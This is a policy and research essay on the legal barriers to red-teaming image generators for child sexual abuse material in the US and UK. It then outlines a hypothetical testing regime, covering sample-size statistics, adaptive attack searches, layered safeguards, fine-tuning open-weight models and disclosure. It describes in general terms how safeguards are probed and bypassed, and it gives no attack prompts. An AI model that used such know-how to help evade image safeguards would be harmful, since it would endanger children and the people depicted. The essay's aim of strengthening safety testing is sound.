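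Different rules apply when the child does not exist. Around the turn of the century, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects fully virtual pictures unless they are obscene. Obscenity is sexual material that is patently offensive and has no serious artistic, literary, political or scientific value. Federal prosecutors can charge people over obscene pictures of invented children, and Pfefferkorn has seen at least six such cases involving AI. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, sexually explicit pictures of children are obscene with only narrow exceptions. The First Amendment therefore probably protects few of the pictures that a child-safety tester looks for.

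A tester cannot know in advance how the law will treat a picture. The image generator may have learned from photographs of real children and could draw a face that resembles one of them. Obscenity depends partly on community standards, so a tester might not know whether a picture is obscene until a trial. Even a lawful picture could cause trouble. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, expected online platforms to report all such material to the authorities, whether or not it was legally protected.

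Prompting a model for CSAM also carries some legal risk. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that a tester who does this is technically asking someone to produce the material, and then possesses it if the model generates it. The company faces legal risk too, because Section 230, the law that shields online services from many claims over what their users post, does not apply to federal crimes.

As of September 2025, no federal law protected companies or researchers who tested whether AI models could produce child sexual abuse material, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). Some states, including Arkansas, had exempted adversarial testing from their possession laws, but testers there could still face federal charges.

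### Evidence that the law deters testing

Between June 2024 and February 2025, Pfefferkorn and her colleagues at Stanford interviewed 52 people about AI-generated CSAM. They concluded that legal risk was hindering red teaming for CSAM at mainstream companies that build AI models, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that employees feared going to prison for doing their jobs, while companies feared prosecution and bad publicity.

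The study dealt mainly with schools and "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Eight of the 52 people interviewed worked for online platforms, including AI companies. The others included nonprofit staff, academics, police officers, state legislators and two victims. The researchers found most interviewees through existing contacts or public contact details, and could not arrange an interview with any company that sells red teaming. The study is good evidence that the fear exists and affects decisions, but it cannot show how many developers test less because of it or how many failures they miss.

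David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that his organisation would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky. A government report commissioned under President Biden also noted the legal barriers and called for more research on how to test for CSAM.

Some developers, including Black Forest Labs, test anyway. Anthropic, though best known for Claude models that answer in text, told Mithani that its in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material. Thorn's principles, which several large developers have pledged to follow, include red teaming for AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

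Few companies describe this testing in public, possibly because they fear legal consequences. As a result, outsiders cannot tell a company that tests quietly from one that does not test.

Companies may also worry about how the public will interpret the results. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, an industry guide, points out that finding more harmful outputs can mean that a company has tested more widely or improved its detection.

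### The case for a safe harbour

In *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, a New York Times opinion piece, Pfefferkorn (2026) argued that existing law frightens companies away from testing their models for CSAM because it does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. She wants Congress to create a narrow safe harbour, a legal rule that would protect companies that do this testing if they meet certain conditions.

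Pfefferkorn's main precedent comes from computer security. Researchers who looked for weaknesses in other people's systems once risked prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and that risk discouraged them from reporting what they found. In 2022 the Department of Justice adopted a policy against charging "good-faith security research" under that law. According to Newser, Pfefferkorn noted that the change came only after major hacks by Russian adversaries, and urged Congress not to wait as long this time.

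Safe harbours for security research are a helpful but incomplete model for image testing. Security researchers can often demonstrate a flaw without doing any damage, but a successful test for CSAM produces an image that could harm a real child if it leaked. A safe harbour for image testing would therefore also need rules about storage and deletion.

Without Congress, the Department of Justice could protect testers by publishing a letter saying it will not prosecute them, or a president could issue an executive order. But a later administration can withdraw either, as President Trump did with Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn doubts that these would work for a whole industry. A statute would last longer than a letter or an order. She points to the REPORT Act of 2024, a short law that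 made companies keep their reports of CSAM for a year and passed the Senate by unanimous consent.

Congress had created no such protection by January 2026, when Pfefferkorn called for immediate hearings. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks the states to enable a safe harbour for good-faith efforts to prevent CSAM, but state laws such as Arkansas's leave the federal risk in place.

Offenders could pose as testers to claim the protection of a safe harbour. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. That would make impostors easier to exclude, but it would leave out academics and journalists, who found many of the known failures in image generators. A company could hire some of them, though it would then have a say in who tested its products.

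Pfefferkorn has also met political resistance from people who think that making red teaming safer would help large technology companies that deserve punishment. A narrow law could partly address this objection by protecting testing while leaving companies liable for what their products do after release.

It is harder to know whether companies would use the protection. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a blog post about Pfefferkorn's article, questions whether xAI wants a safer model even if the law changes. The Grok events give this doubt some support, because most of the pictures in the published estimates showed adults, and xAI could have tested swimwear edits on photographs of consenting adults without any risk of creating CSAM. A safe harbour would help companies that want to test for CSAM but would not make reluctant ones do so.

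### Britain's new offence and testing defence

Britain has gone further than the United States. Making, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM was already illegal in Britain, but owning a model tuned to produce it was not. The Internet Watch Foundation found a web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims of abuse, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026).

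The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on April 29, bans such models and provides for lawful testing. Its parts take effect at different times.

| Sections | What they do | Status in the August 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| 72 to 74 | Ban making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator of child sexual abuse images | Not in force |
| 99 | Bans making, adapting or supplying a generator of fake intimate images of adults | In force since June 29 |
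| 111 and 112 | Let a minister create a defence for authorised testers | In force since June 29 |

The maximum sentence under sections 72 to 74 is five years in prison. The offence covers programs, electronic files and online services that someone has "made or adapted for use" in creating CSAM, so it could apply to a small add-on file as well as a complete model. People have a defence if they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what they possessed or supplied. The government says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers.

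Testers of open-weight models could still face legal risk. The best way to find out whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning is to fine-tune the model and test it, but for CSAM this might create a banned generator. The Act provides a defence for people who prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A careful tester might succeed with that defence, but would have to raise it after being charged.

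Section 111 is meant to protect testers in advance. It lets the Secretary of State, a senior minister, make regulations that provide a defence for authorised people who investigate whether someone has built a system to create prohibited material, or test whether an ordinary system could be used to create it. The minister can attach conditions, charge fees and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation could become authorised testers.

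The section is in force, but it only gives the minister a power. Testers have no defence under it until regulations exist and the minister has authorised them to test. The government does not appear to have made any regulations yet.

According to a government memorandum published by the UK Parliament, a new criminal offence may be needed for authorised testers who seriously breach their safety conditions, because the material is sensitive. The maximum penalty would be a fine. This seems a reasonable compromise, since it would punish careless handling without threatening testers with prison for a breach of procedure.

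The defence can also cover harms other than CSAM. An earlier version of the bill limited it to that material, but Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that the government had widened it to include extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent and advice on grooming children. Section 112 lists the offences, which include creating a fake intimate image of an adult and asking someone else to create one. Testers can often avoid those two offences by using photographs of adults who consent, which children cannot do.

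Section 99 gives developers a reason to test for fake nudes of adults. Anyone charged with making or supplying a generator of such images has a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use without the subject's consent. Records of thorough tests would help a developer prove this. However, the testing defence in section 112 cannot cover this offence unless the minister adds the offence to that section's list.

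The Act allows authorised people to test but does not require anyone to. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the reform but said testing should be mandatory. A British authorisation would not protect a company from American prosecutors, so a developer with staff in both countries would probably have to keep this testing in Britain.

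### Testing without making illegal pictures

Developers can look for warning signs without generating CSAM. A tester can check separately whether a model can draw children and whether it can draw nude adults, since a model that can do both may be able to combine them. Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* describes a related method, in which testers use adult sexual content to assess whether a model could produce CSAM.

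These methods can justify caution, but they do not give a failure rate. Suppose a product draws children reliably and lets adult nudity through on 2% of requests. Its safeguards might block nearly every attempt to combine the two, because the developer trained them specifically to block CSAM. They might also fail on more than 2% of attempts, for example if the nudity classifier was trained only on pictures of adults. The separate tests would give the same results in both cases.

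A clean result is also weak evidence of safety. The filtered models in the experiment with children and glasses could still generate children wearing glasses, and nobody outside a legally authorised setting can check how closely such a proxy matches CSAM.

Testers can also examine one safeguard at a time. A company can test a prompt filter without connecting it to an image generator, so no picture can result. It can test an output classifier on known CSAM with the help of an organisation that may lawfully hold it. In the United States, only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children has federal authorisation to handle this material, according to Mithani. Neither test shows what gets through when a prompt filter, a trained model and an output classifier work together. A classifier that recognises old photographs may also miss newly generated pictures.

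Working through partners is slow. Rust-Smith said that when one of Thorn's models performs badly, the engineers have to wait for feedback from people who are allowed to look at the material. A developer working on ordinary nudity can inspect the mistakes, change the model and test it again the same day. Pfefferkorn described the testers as working "with one hand tied behind their backs", a constraint that people trying to produce CSAM do not have.

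### The cost of looking

Legal permission would not remove the harm to testers. Content moderators, police officers and data labellers who view child abuse material can suffer serious emotional effects. Red teamers may also be burdened by having asked for the image themselves. The British government plans an expert group to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support researchers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

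People can encounter such material outside formal tests. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix about a Business Insider report based on interviews with about a dozen people who helped train xAI's chatbot. The trainers had seen many users ask for AI-generated CSAM.

Automation can reduce exposure, since a language model can write requests and a vision-language model can judge the pictures. But somebody has to check the judge. If r is the judge's recall and d the margin of error that the tester will accept, the number of true violations needed to measure recall is about

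n = 1.96² · r(1 − r) / d²

For a recall of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, n is about 138 violating pictures. If three people label each picture so that the tester can measure their agreement, they will view violating pictures about 415 times in total, in addition to the harmless pictures in the sample. The tester would need another set for each image generator on which the judge might behave differently.

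This harm to testers is a good reason to share labelled image sets, so that each company does not have to expose its own staff. Researchers can share images of violence or adult nudity under suitable access controls, but the law prevents most of them from holding CSAM.

### Rules that deter outside researchers

Companies' own rules can discourage tests that the law allows. A usage policy normally forbids customers from trying to produce certain content, which is what a safety tester does. The company can close the tester's account or threaten legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that developers promise not to suspend or threaten legal action against researchers who act in good faith. It also warns that companies may favour researchers who share their values.

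Few researchers have firm protection of this kind. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* assessed seven leading developers of generative AI and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. AI researchers also depend on having accounts more than social media researchers do, because most AI-generated content is not public.

Despite these rules, outsiders have tested commercial image generators for nudity, hate and forged documents. The rules probably deter cautious universities more than security companies, which can gain business by finding a failure.

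A developer's promise would do little to protect researchers who test for CSAM, because a company cannot waive criminal law. The company's monitoring may also flag a researcher as an offender, which could lead to a report to the authorities. Exempting anyone who claimed to be doing research would be dangerous, so a workable exception would require the company to know who the tester is beforehand.

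### Illegal and distressing text

Testers of text models face some of the same problems. British law makes it an offence to possess advice on sexually abusing children, and a chatbot could write such advice during a test. This is why the new testing defence can cover written material as well as pictures. Detailed descriptions of abuse or torture can also distress the people who read and score them. The usage policies that deter outside researchers generally apply to chatbots too.

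The legal risk is still greater for images. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that a company's potential liability is much more clear-cut for images than for text-only chatbots. Text testers can also study many severe dangers without creating the harmful thing. For example, a biologist can read a model's instructions for growing a virus without growing it, but a tester who generates CSAM has already made the prohibited material.

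These differences help explain why CSAM testing is hard to find in published evaluations of image generators, but they explain much less about tests for other harms. In most cases, the law does not stop a developer from checking whether its model draws hateful caricatures, gore or adult nudity, and many researchers have run such tests on commercial products. CSAM law also does not explain why Google's card for Nano Banana 2 gives no safety figures for any kind of harm.

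## What an equally strong testing regime would require

For most harms, developers can legally test image generators as thoroughly as text models. Suppose a hypothetical company wants to do this for Larkspur, an image generator in a chat app. Users can upload photographs and revise pictures over many messages, and the company expects them to make ten million pictures a day. The company also plans to let anyone download the weights of a smaller version, Larkspur Mini.

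### Rules and thresholds before results

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests advanced AI models and advises developers on testing. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes a five-step process. The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, whom they must stop and what assumptions it is making. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments and decides whether all this is sufficient.

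Larkspur's developer writes a rule for each harm. For photo editing, the rule might be that Larkspur must not show a recognisable person from an uploaded photograph nude, in underwear or in swimwear. The developer asks people who work with victims of image abuse to comment on the draft, then adds examples of borderline pictures. The rule also requires judges to compare each edit with the original photograph, because some harmful changes, such as the removal of a hijab, are invisible in the finished picture.

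The company then decides which results would delay the launch, before it sees any of them. If it waited, it would be tempted to call any results acceptable. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example of a safety case, a structured argument that connects test results to a decision about whether a system is safe enough. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Test | Amount of testing | Result that delays the launch |
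|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 131,000 pictures, one per request | More than four confirmed violations |
| Edits of adults' photographs | 4,300 edits | Any confirmed sexualised edit |
| Harmless requests that sound risky | 2,000 requests | More than 10% refused |
| Adaptive search | 60 runs of up to 4,000 attempts | Half the runs succeed within 1,000 attempts |
| Larkspur Mini after fine-tuning | Up to 5,000 training steps | More violations than from models people can already download |

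### Requests the developer has not seen

An equally strong regime would need an outside organisation to write the test requests and keep some of them secret. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, does this for chatbots. Its AILuminate safety benchmark has over 24,000 requests per language, with 12,000 public for practice and 12,000 private for the official test. If an image generator does much better on the public requests than on the private ones, its developer has probably tuned the safeguards to the public set.

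Test requests don't stay private for long, because the developer of a hosted product receives every request a tester sends. The developer could find them in its logs and block them one by one. The outside organisation therefore makes the developer agree not to study the requests, sends some of them from ordinary accounts and replaces part of the set for each new round.

For photo editing, adult volunteers supply the photographs, and testers use the same instructions for each one. They repeat some edits with invented faces. If Larkspur refuses edits to real and invented faces equally often, later tests can rely more on invented faces and less on volunteers' photographs.

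Testers measure the effect of longer conversations by making the same harmful request over one, four and eight messages. They also use simulated users that change their approach after a refusal. The tests cover every place where Larkspur's pictures appear, including any account that posts them publicly. xAI did not assess that kind of account separately for Grok.

### Independent judges

An AI judge screens the pictures, and people who don't work for the developer check every picture it flags. They also label a separate sample of Larkspur's pictures to measure how many violations the judge misses, since the judge's recall on another image generator could be very different.

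Random unflagged pictures are a poor source for that sample. If one picture in 10,000 breaks a rule, people would have to review about a million pictures to find 100 violations. Testers can find violations faster by switching off some safeguards, but the violations they find this way may be easier to recognise than those that get past the whole system. Testers should therefore also include violations found by the adaptive search and use a cautious estimate of recall.

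### How many clean pictures are enough

Larkspur's developer wants to show that fewer than one in 10,000 pictures from ordinary requests breaks a rule. If n independent pictures are all clean, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate p is about 3 / n. This follows from (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The company therefore needs about 30,000 clean pictures. Medical researchers use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far. It credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

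This calculation assumes that the judge notices every violation. If it catches only a share r, the chance of finding a violation in any one picture falls from p to rp, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (r · n)

With a judge that catches 70% of violations, the company needs about 43,000 pictures without a detected violation, or 50,000 if the judge really catches only 60%.

The pictures also have to be independent. If testers made 30 pictures from each of 1,000 requests, they would have 30,000 pictures but might learn much less than they would from 30,000 different requests. In the extreme case, where a request either always fails or never does, the upper bound would be 3 / 1,000, or 0.3%, which is 30 times as high. Using a different request for each picture avoids this problem if the requests are a random sample of what people ask for. Before launch, the company can approximate such a sample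 with requests from a trial group or an earlier product.

An average across all requests can also hide a dangerous feature. If edits of real people's photographs made up 2% of requests, a sample of 30,000 would contain only 600 of them, and the upper bound on their violation rate would be 0.5%. A separate test of 4,300 edits would lower that bound to about 0.1%, even with a judge that catches 70% of violations. Edits of the same person's photograph may succeed or fail together, so the test needs photographs of many volunteers.

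A rule that allows no violations will often reject a good product. If Larkspur really failed once in 30,000 pictures, three times better than required, it would have only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 pictures without a violation. The company can allow up to c violations if it tests more pictures. It then finds the λ for which

Σ e^(−λ) λᵏ / k! = 0.05, summed over k from 0 to c

and tests n = λ / (r · p) pictures. For c = 4, λ is about 9.15, so the company needs about 92,000 pictures with a perfect judge or 131,000 with one that catches 70%. The same product would then pass about 80% of the time. The company has to fix the sample size in advance, because if it kept testing until it got 30,000 clean pictures in a row, it would eventually succeed with almost any product.

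A generator that passes could still do a lot of harm. At a rate of one violation in 10,000, Larkspur's ten million pictures a day would include 1,000 violations. To show that the number was below one a day, testers would need to check 30 million pictures, which is three days of Larkspur's entire output, and find no violations. No practical test before the launch can show that violations are that rare, so the company also has to sample pictures from real use afterwards.

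The upper bound is not a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such a bound in later decisions out of caution can backfire. They recommend Bayesian methods, which combine the test result with earlier evidence, such as the failure rate of a previous version.

When a test finds no violations, the estimated violation rate depends on the starting assumption, or prior. Two common priors meant to add little information give average estimates of about 1 / n and 1 / (2n), where n is the number of pictures tested. After 30,000 clean pictures, the first gives an estimate of 333 violations a day from Larkspur and the second 167. A company could choose a prior that makes its product look safer, so it should publish the prior before the test and report the upper bound as well.

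### Users who keep trying

The upper bound applies only to requests drawn at random from ordinary use. If one ordinary request in 20,000 contained a phrase that always defeated the safeguards, Larkspur would meet its target, but anyone who found the phrase could get a prohibited picture every time.

Testers need an adaptive search with a stated budget. In such a search, each attempt depends on the previous ones, so 4,000 failed attempts are not 4,000 independent trials. A complete run can count as one trial if the runs start separately and share no information. If none of 60 such runs succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that another run of the same kind succeeds is about 5% (3 / 60), though a better search method might still succeed easily.

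White Circle's search got nudity out of all three commercial products in its main results, so a rule that allowed no successful attacks would probably keep most products off the market. Larkspur's rule is instead based on how much effort a successful attack takes. Testers repeat some runs with ordinary accounts that the company may suspend, because opening new accounts adds to a real user's effort.

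Human experts also search for failures. The Tech Coalition notes that they can find new kinds that automated testing misses, but that manual tests generally aren't meant to give statistically representative results. Larkspur's testers therefore report how many hours the experts worked and what kinds of failure they found, but don't calculate a failure rate from them.

### Which layer refused

A user of a hosted product usually sees only that it refused. Larkspur's testers get a record of every attempt, with the original request, any rewritten version and each layer's decision. They can use these records to tell whether the layers catch different violations. If the prompt filter and the output classifier each miss 10% of harmful attempts, together they could miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, or 10% if the same attempts get past both.

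Testers also need to switch off individual safety layers. If the prompt filter refuses nearly every test request, few pictures reach the output classifier, and a weak classifier could go unnoticed until someone finds a way past the filter.

Kale and colleagues list assessing safeguards, both individually and within the whole system, among the open problems in child safety. They note that most assessments cover a single model and that companies may lack an incentive to let outsiders examine more.

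### Illegal content

Under Britain's new testing defence, the developer could eventually give the complete product to an authorised organisation, which would test it for CSAM and return the number of attempts and failures but no pictures. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, AISI says it expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations. AISI is helping the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, design the conditions.

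Authorised organisations might also be able to examine modified models. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers could permit these organisations to possess a generator of child sexual abuse images for purposes such as testing what it can do.

In the United States, the Tech Coalition has created a standard template for reporting AI-generated CSAM, including material from red teaming, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The template shows investigators when a report comes from a test and has no typical suspect or victim, which helps them decide which reports are urgent, but it does not give testers immunity.

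Kale and colleagues also call for audits that produce no images. Researchers might, for example, examine a model's weights for signs that it can combine children with sexual content. Nobody has yet shown that this works for CSAM, so Larkspur's developer would still have to rely partly on lawful proxies.

### The downloadable version

Testers remove Larkspur Mini's filters and fine-tune the model, as an attacker would, but use lawful material in place of the prohibited kind. They repeat the tests after 100, 1,000 and 5,000 steps and report the number of training images, the computing cost and the failure rate at each stage. If the safeguards disappear after 100 steps, the developer knows before release that they will do little to stop anyone willing to fine-tune the model.

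Comparing a new model with existing ones stops the company from releasing a tool that makes abuse easier than it already is. This standard is lenient, because a model as bad as its competitors would pass. A stricter company could also set a fixed limit.

### Retesting and publication

A new model, a changed filter or a new button can make old results obsolete, so the company repeats a short test after every change to the safeguards and the full test before each major release. In 2024, AISI also listed outside developments, including newly discovered ways around safeguards, as a reason to test again. After launch, people label a random sample of Larkspur's pictures each week, and the company adds failures reported by users or researchers to the next set of private test requests.

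The company publishes its rules, thresholds, sample sizes, search budgets and results, along with the judge's error rates. It withholds the requests that worked, the search program and anything else that would help someone repeat an attack.

Computer security has an established procedure for reporting flaws to developers, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) reports that AI testers and computer security testers still work mostly in separate communities. Larkspur's developer sets up an address that people monitor and agrees on a deadline for repairs, after which researchers may publish the type of failure and how often it occurs.

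### Parts that already exist

AILuminate is the closest model for a shared benchmark. It covers 12 hazard categories, uses a tuned group of AI judges and awards grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". The top grade requires that fewer than 0.1% of replies break the rules. The other grades compare a chatbot with a reference system, and "Good" means it has between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as that system. A chatbot graded "Good" could therefore still be unsafe if the reference system was unsafe.

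The safety benchmark includes only single-turn conversations. A draft jailbreak benchmark, also from MLCommons, adds attacks that combine a picture with text, but the models it tests answer in text. MLCommons lists a version for image generators as in development. Its policy for unfinished benchmarks is to focus on open-weight models without naming them, so early results may not help anyone choose between products.

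Child-safety groups have concentrated on standards for developers. In December 2025, AISI and Thorn published a protocol for preventing AI-generated CSAM that covers training, release and the sites that host models. Thorn (2025) says technical standards make third-party audits possible. AISI acknowledges that reliably detecting CSAM in training data and model output remains unsolved.

IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, has a similar project that applies to text, images, video and audio, whether or not the developer releases the weights. Its working group voted in September 2025 to send the draft to a ballot, according to Thorn's *Safety by design one year of progress*. The document is a recommended practice, so developers would not have to follow it.

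A British minister was asked in January 2026 whether the government would make the AISI and Thorn recommendations mandatory, and did not rule it out but made no commitment (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) wants the government to require evaluations before release. In a poll reported in IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 78% of respondents agreed that AI companies should have to test for harms before releasing a product.

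Larkspur's developer could adapt an existing process from AISI, a benchmark design from MLCommons and child safety guidance from Thorn. It would still have to create most of the tests for photo editing, long conversations and fine-tuned weights, or commission them from researchers who have built smaller versions.

### Cost

The plan requires 131,000 ordinary pictures and up to 240,000 search attempts. If each cost ten cents, the total would be at most about $37,000, which a company with millions of users could afford. Quaye and colleagues generated more than 138,000 pictures for a single study.

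Such testing would cost more in labour than in computing. If three people each spent 30 seconds labelling each of 2,000 pictures, they would work a combined 50 hours. Recruiting volunteers, hiring experts and setting up secure access would take much longer. OpenAI released two image models within two months in 2026, so slow testing could also delay products.

A shared regime would reduce these costs, because developers could use the same private requests, volunteers' photographs and trained annotators. Small updates could get short tests. A small company could also test less, because if its product makes 10,000 pictures a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 means one violation a day on average. But the number of users is a poor guide to the danger of a small developer's open-weight model, because a single download can lead to any number of pictures.

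### Dual use

Test results can help offenders as well as the public. Kale and colleagues warn that transparency lets offenders find vulnerable models. Withholding the requests that worked does not fully solve this problem, because a table of failure rates would still show offenders which model to try.

A developer can fix a serious failure in a hosted product before anyone publishes the failure rate, but it can't fix model weights that people have already downloaded. Results that compare downloadable models' ability to produce CSAM should therefore go to developers, regulators and hosting sites, but not to the public. A hosted product's overall failure rate gives an attacker little practical help, so keeping it secret is much harder to justify.

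### Disagreement about what is harmful

Quaye and colleagues argue that safety can have no universal definition, because people's judgments of it depend on their values and experiences. A common test could impose one country's views of nudity, religion or politics on everyone else.

Developers could each declare their own rules on swimwear or religious satire, and testers would use the same method to measure whether each product followed its developer's rules. Testers could also report how annotators from different groups voted, not just the majority's verdict. According to *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, from MLCommons, the organization aims to make its tests of multimodal models culturally grounded. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) discusses public participation as a way to bring communities' concerns into red teaming.

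If companies could write all the rules they are tested against, a company could pass by writing weak ones, as xAI could have done by allowing swimwear edits of strangers. The regime therefore needs a small set of rules that apply to every product, including bans on CSAM and on sexual pictures of real people without their consent. People disagree less about these harms than about satire or gore, though they would still have to settle borderline cases. Reporting refusals of harmless requests would also show how much legitimate use a strict policy blocks.

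### Models that people can already download

Testing new products does not stop offenders from using old open-weight models. AISI states that checking a base model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, especially when people run the model on their own computers.

But a test before release can still affect the next model. If fine-tuning quickly turns Larkspur Mini into a better tool for abuse than anything already available, the developer can keep the model on its own servers or change its training. Hosting sites could require the test results before accepting a model, but they would also need a way to check the many variants that users upload. Kale and colleagues describe automated assessment of such models as another open problem, partly because some existing methods would require prompting them for CSAM, which is illegal in the United States.
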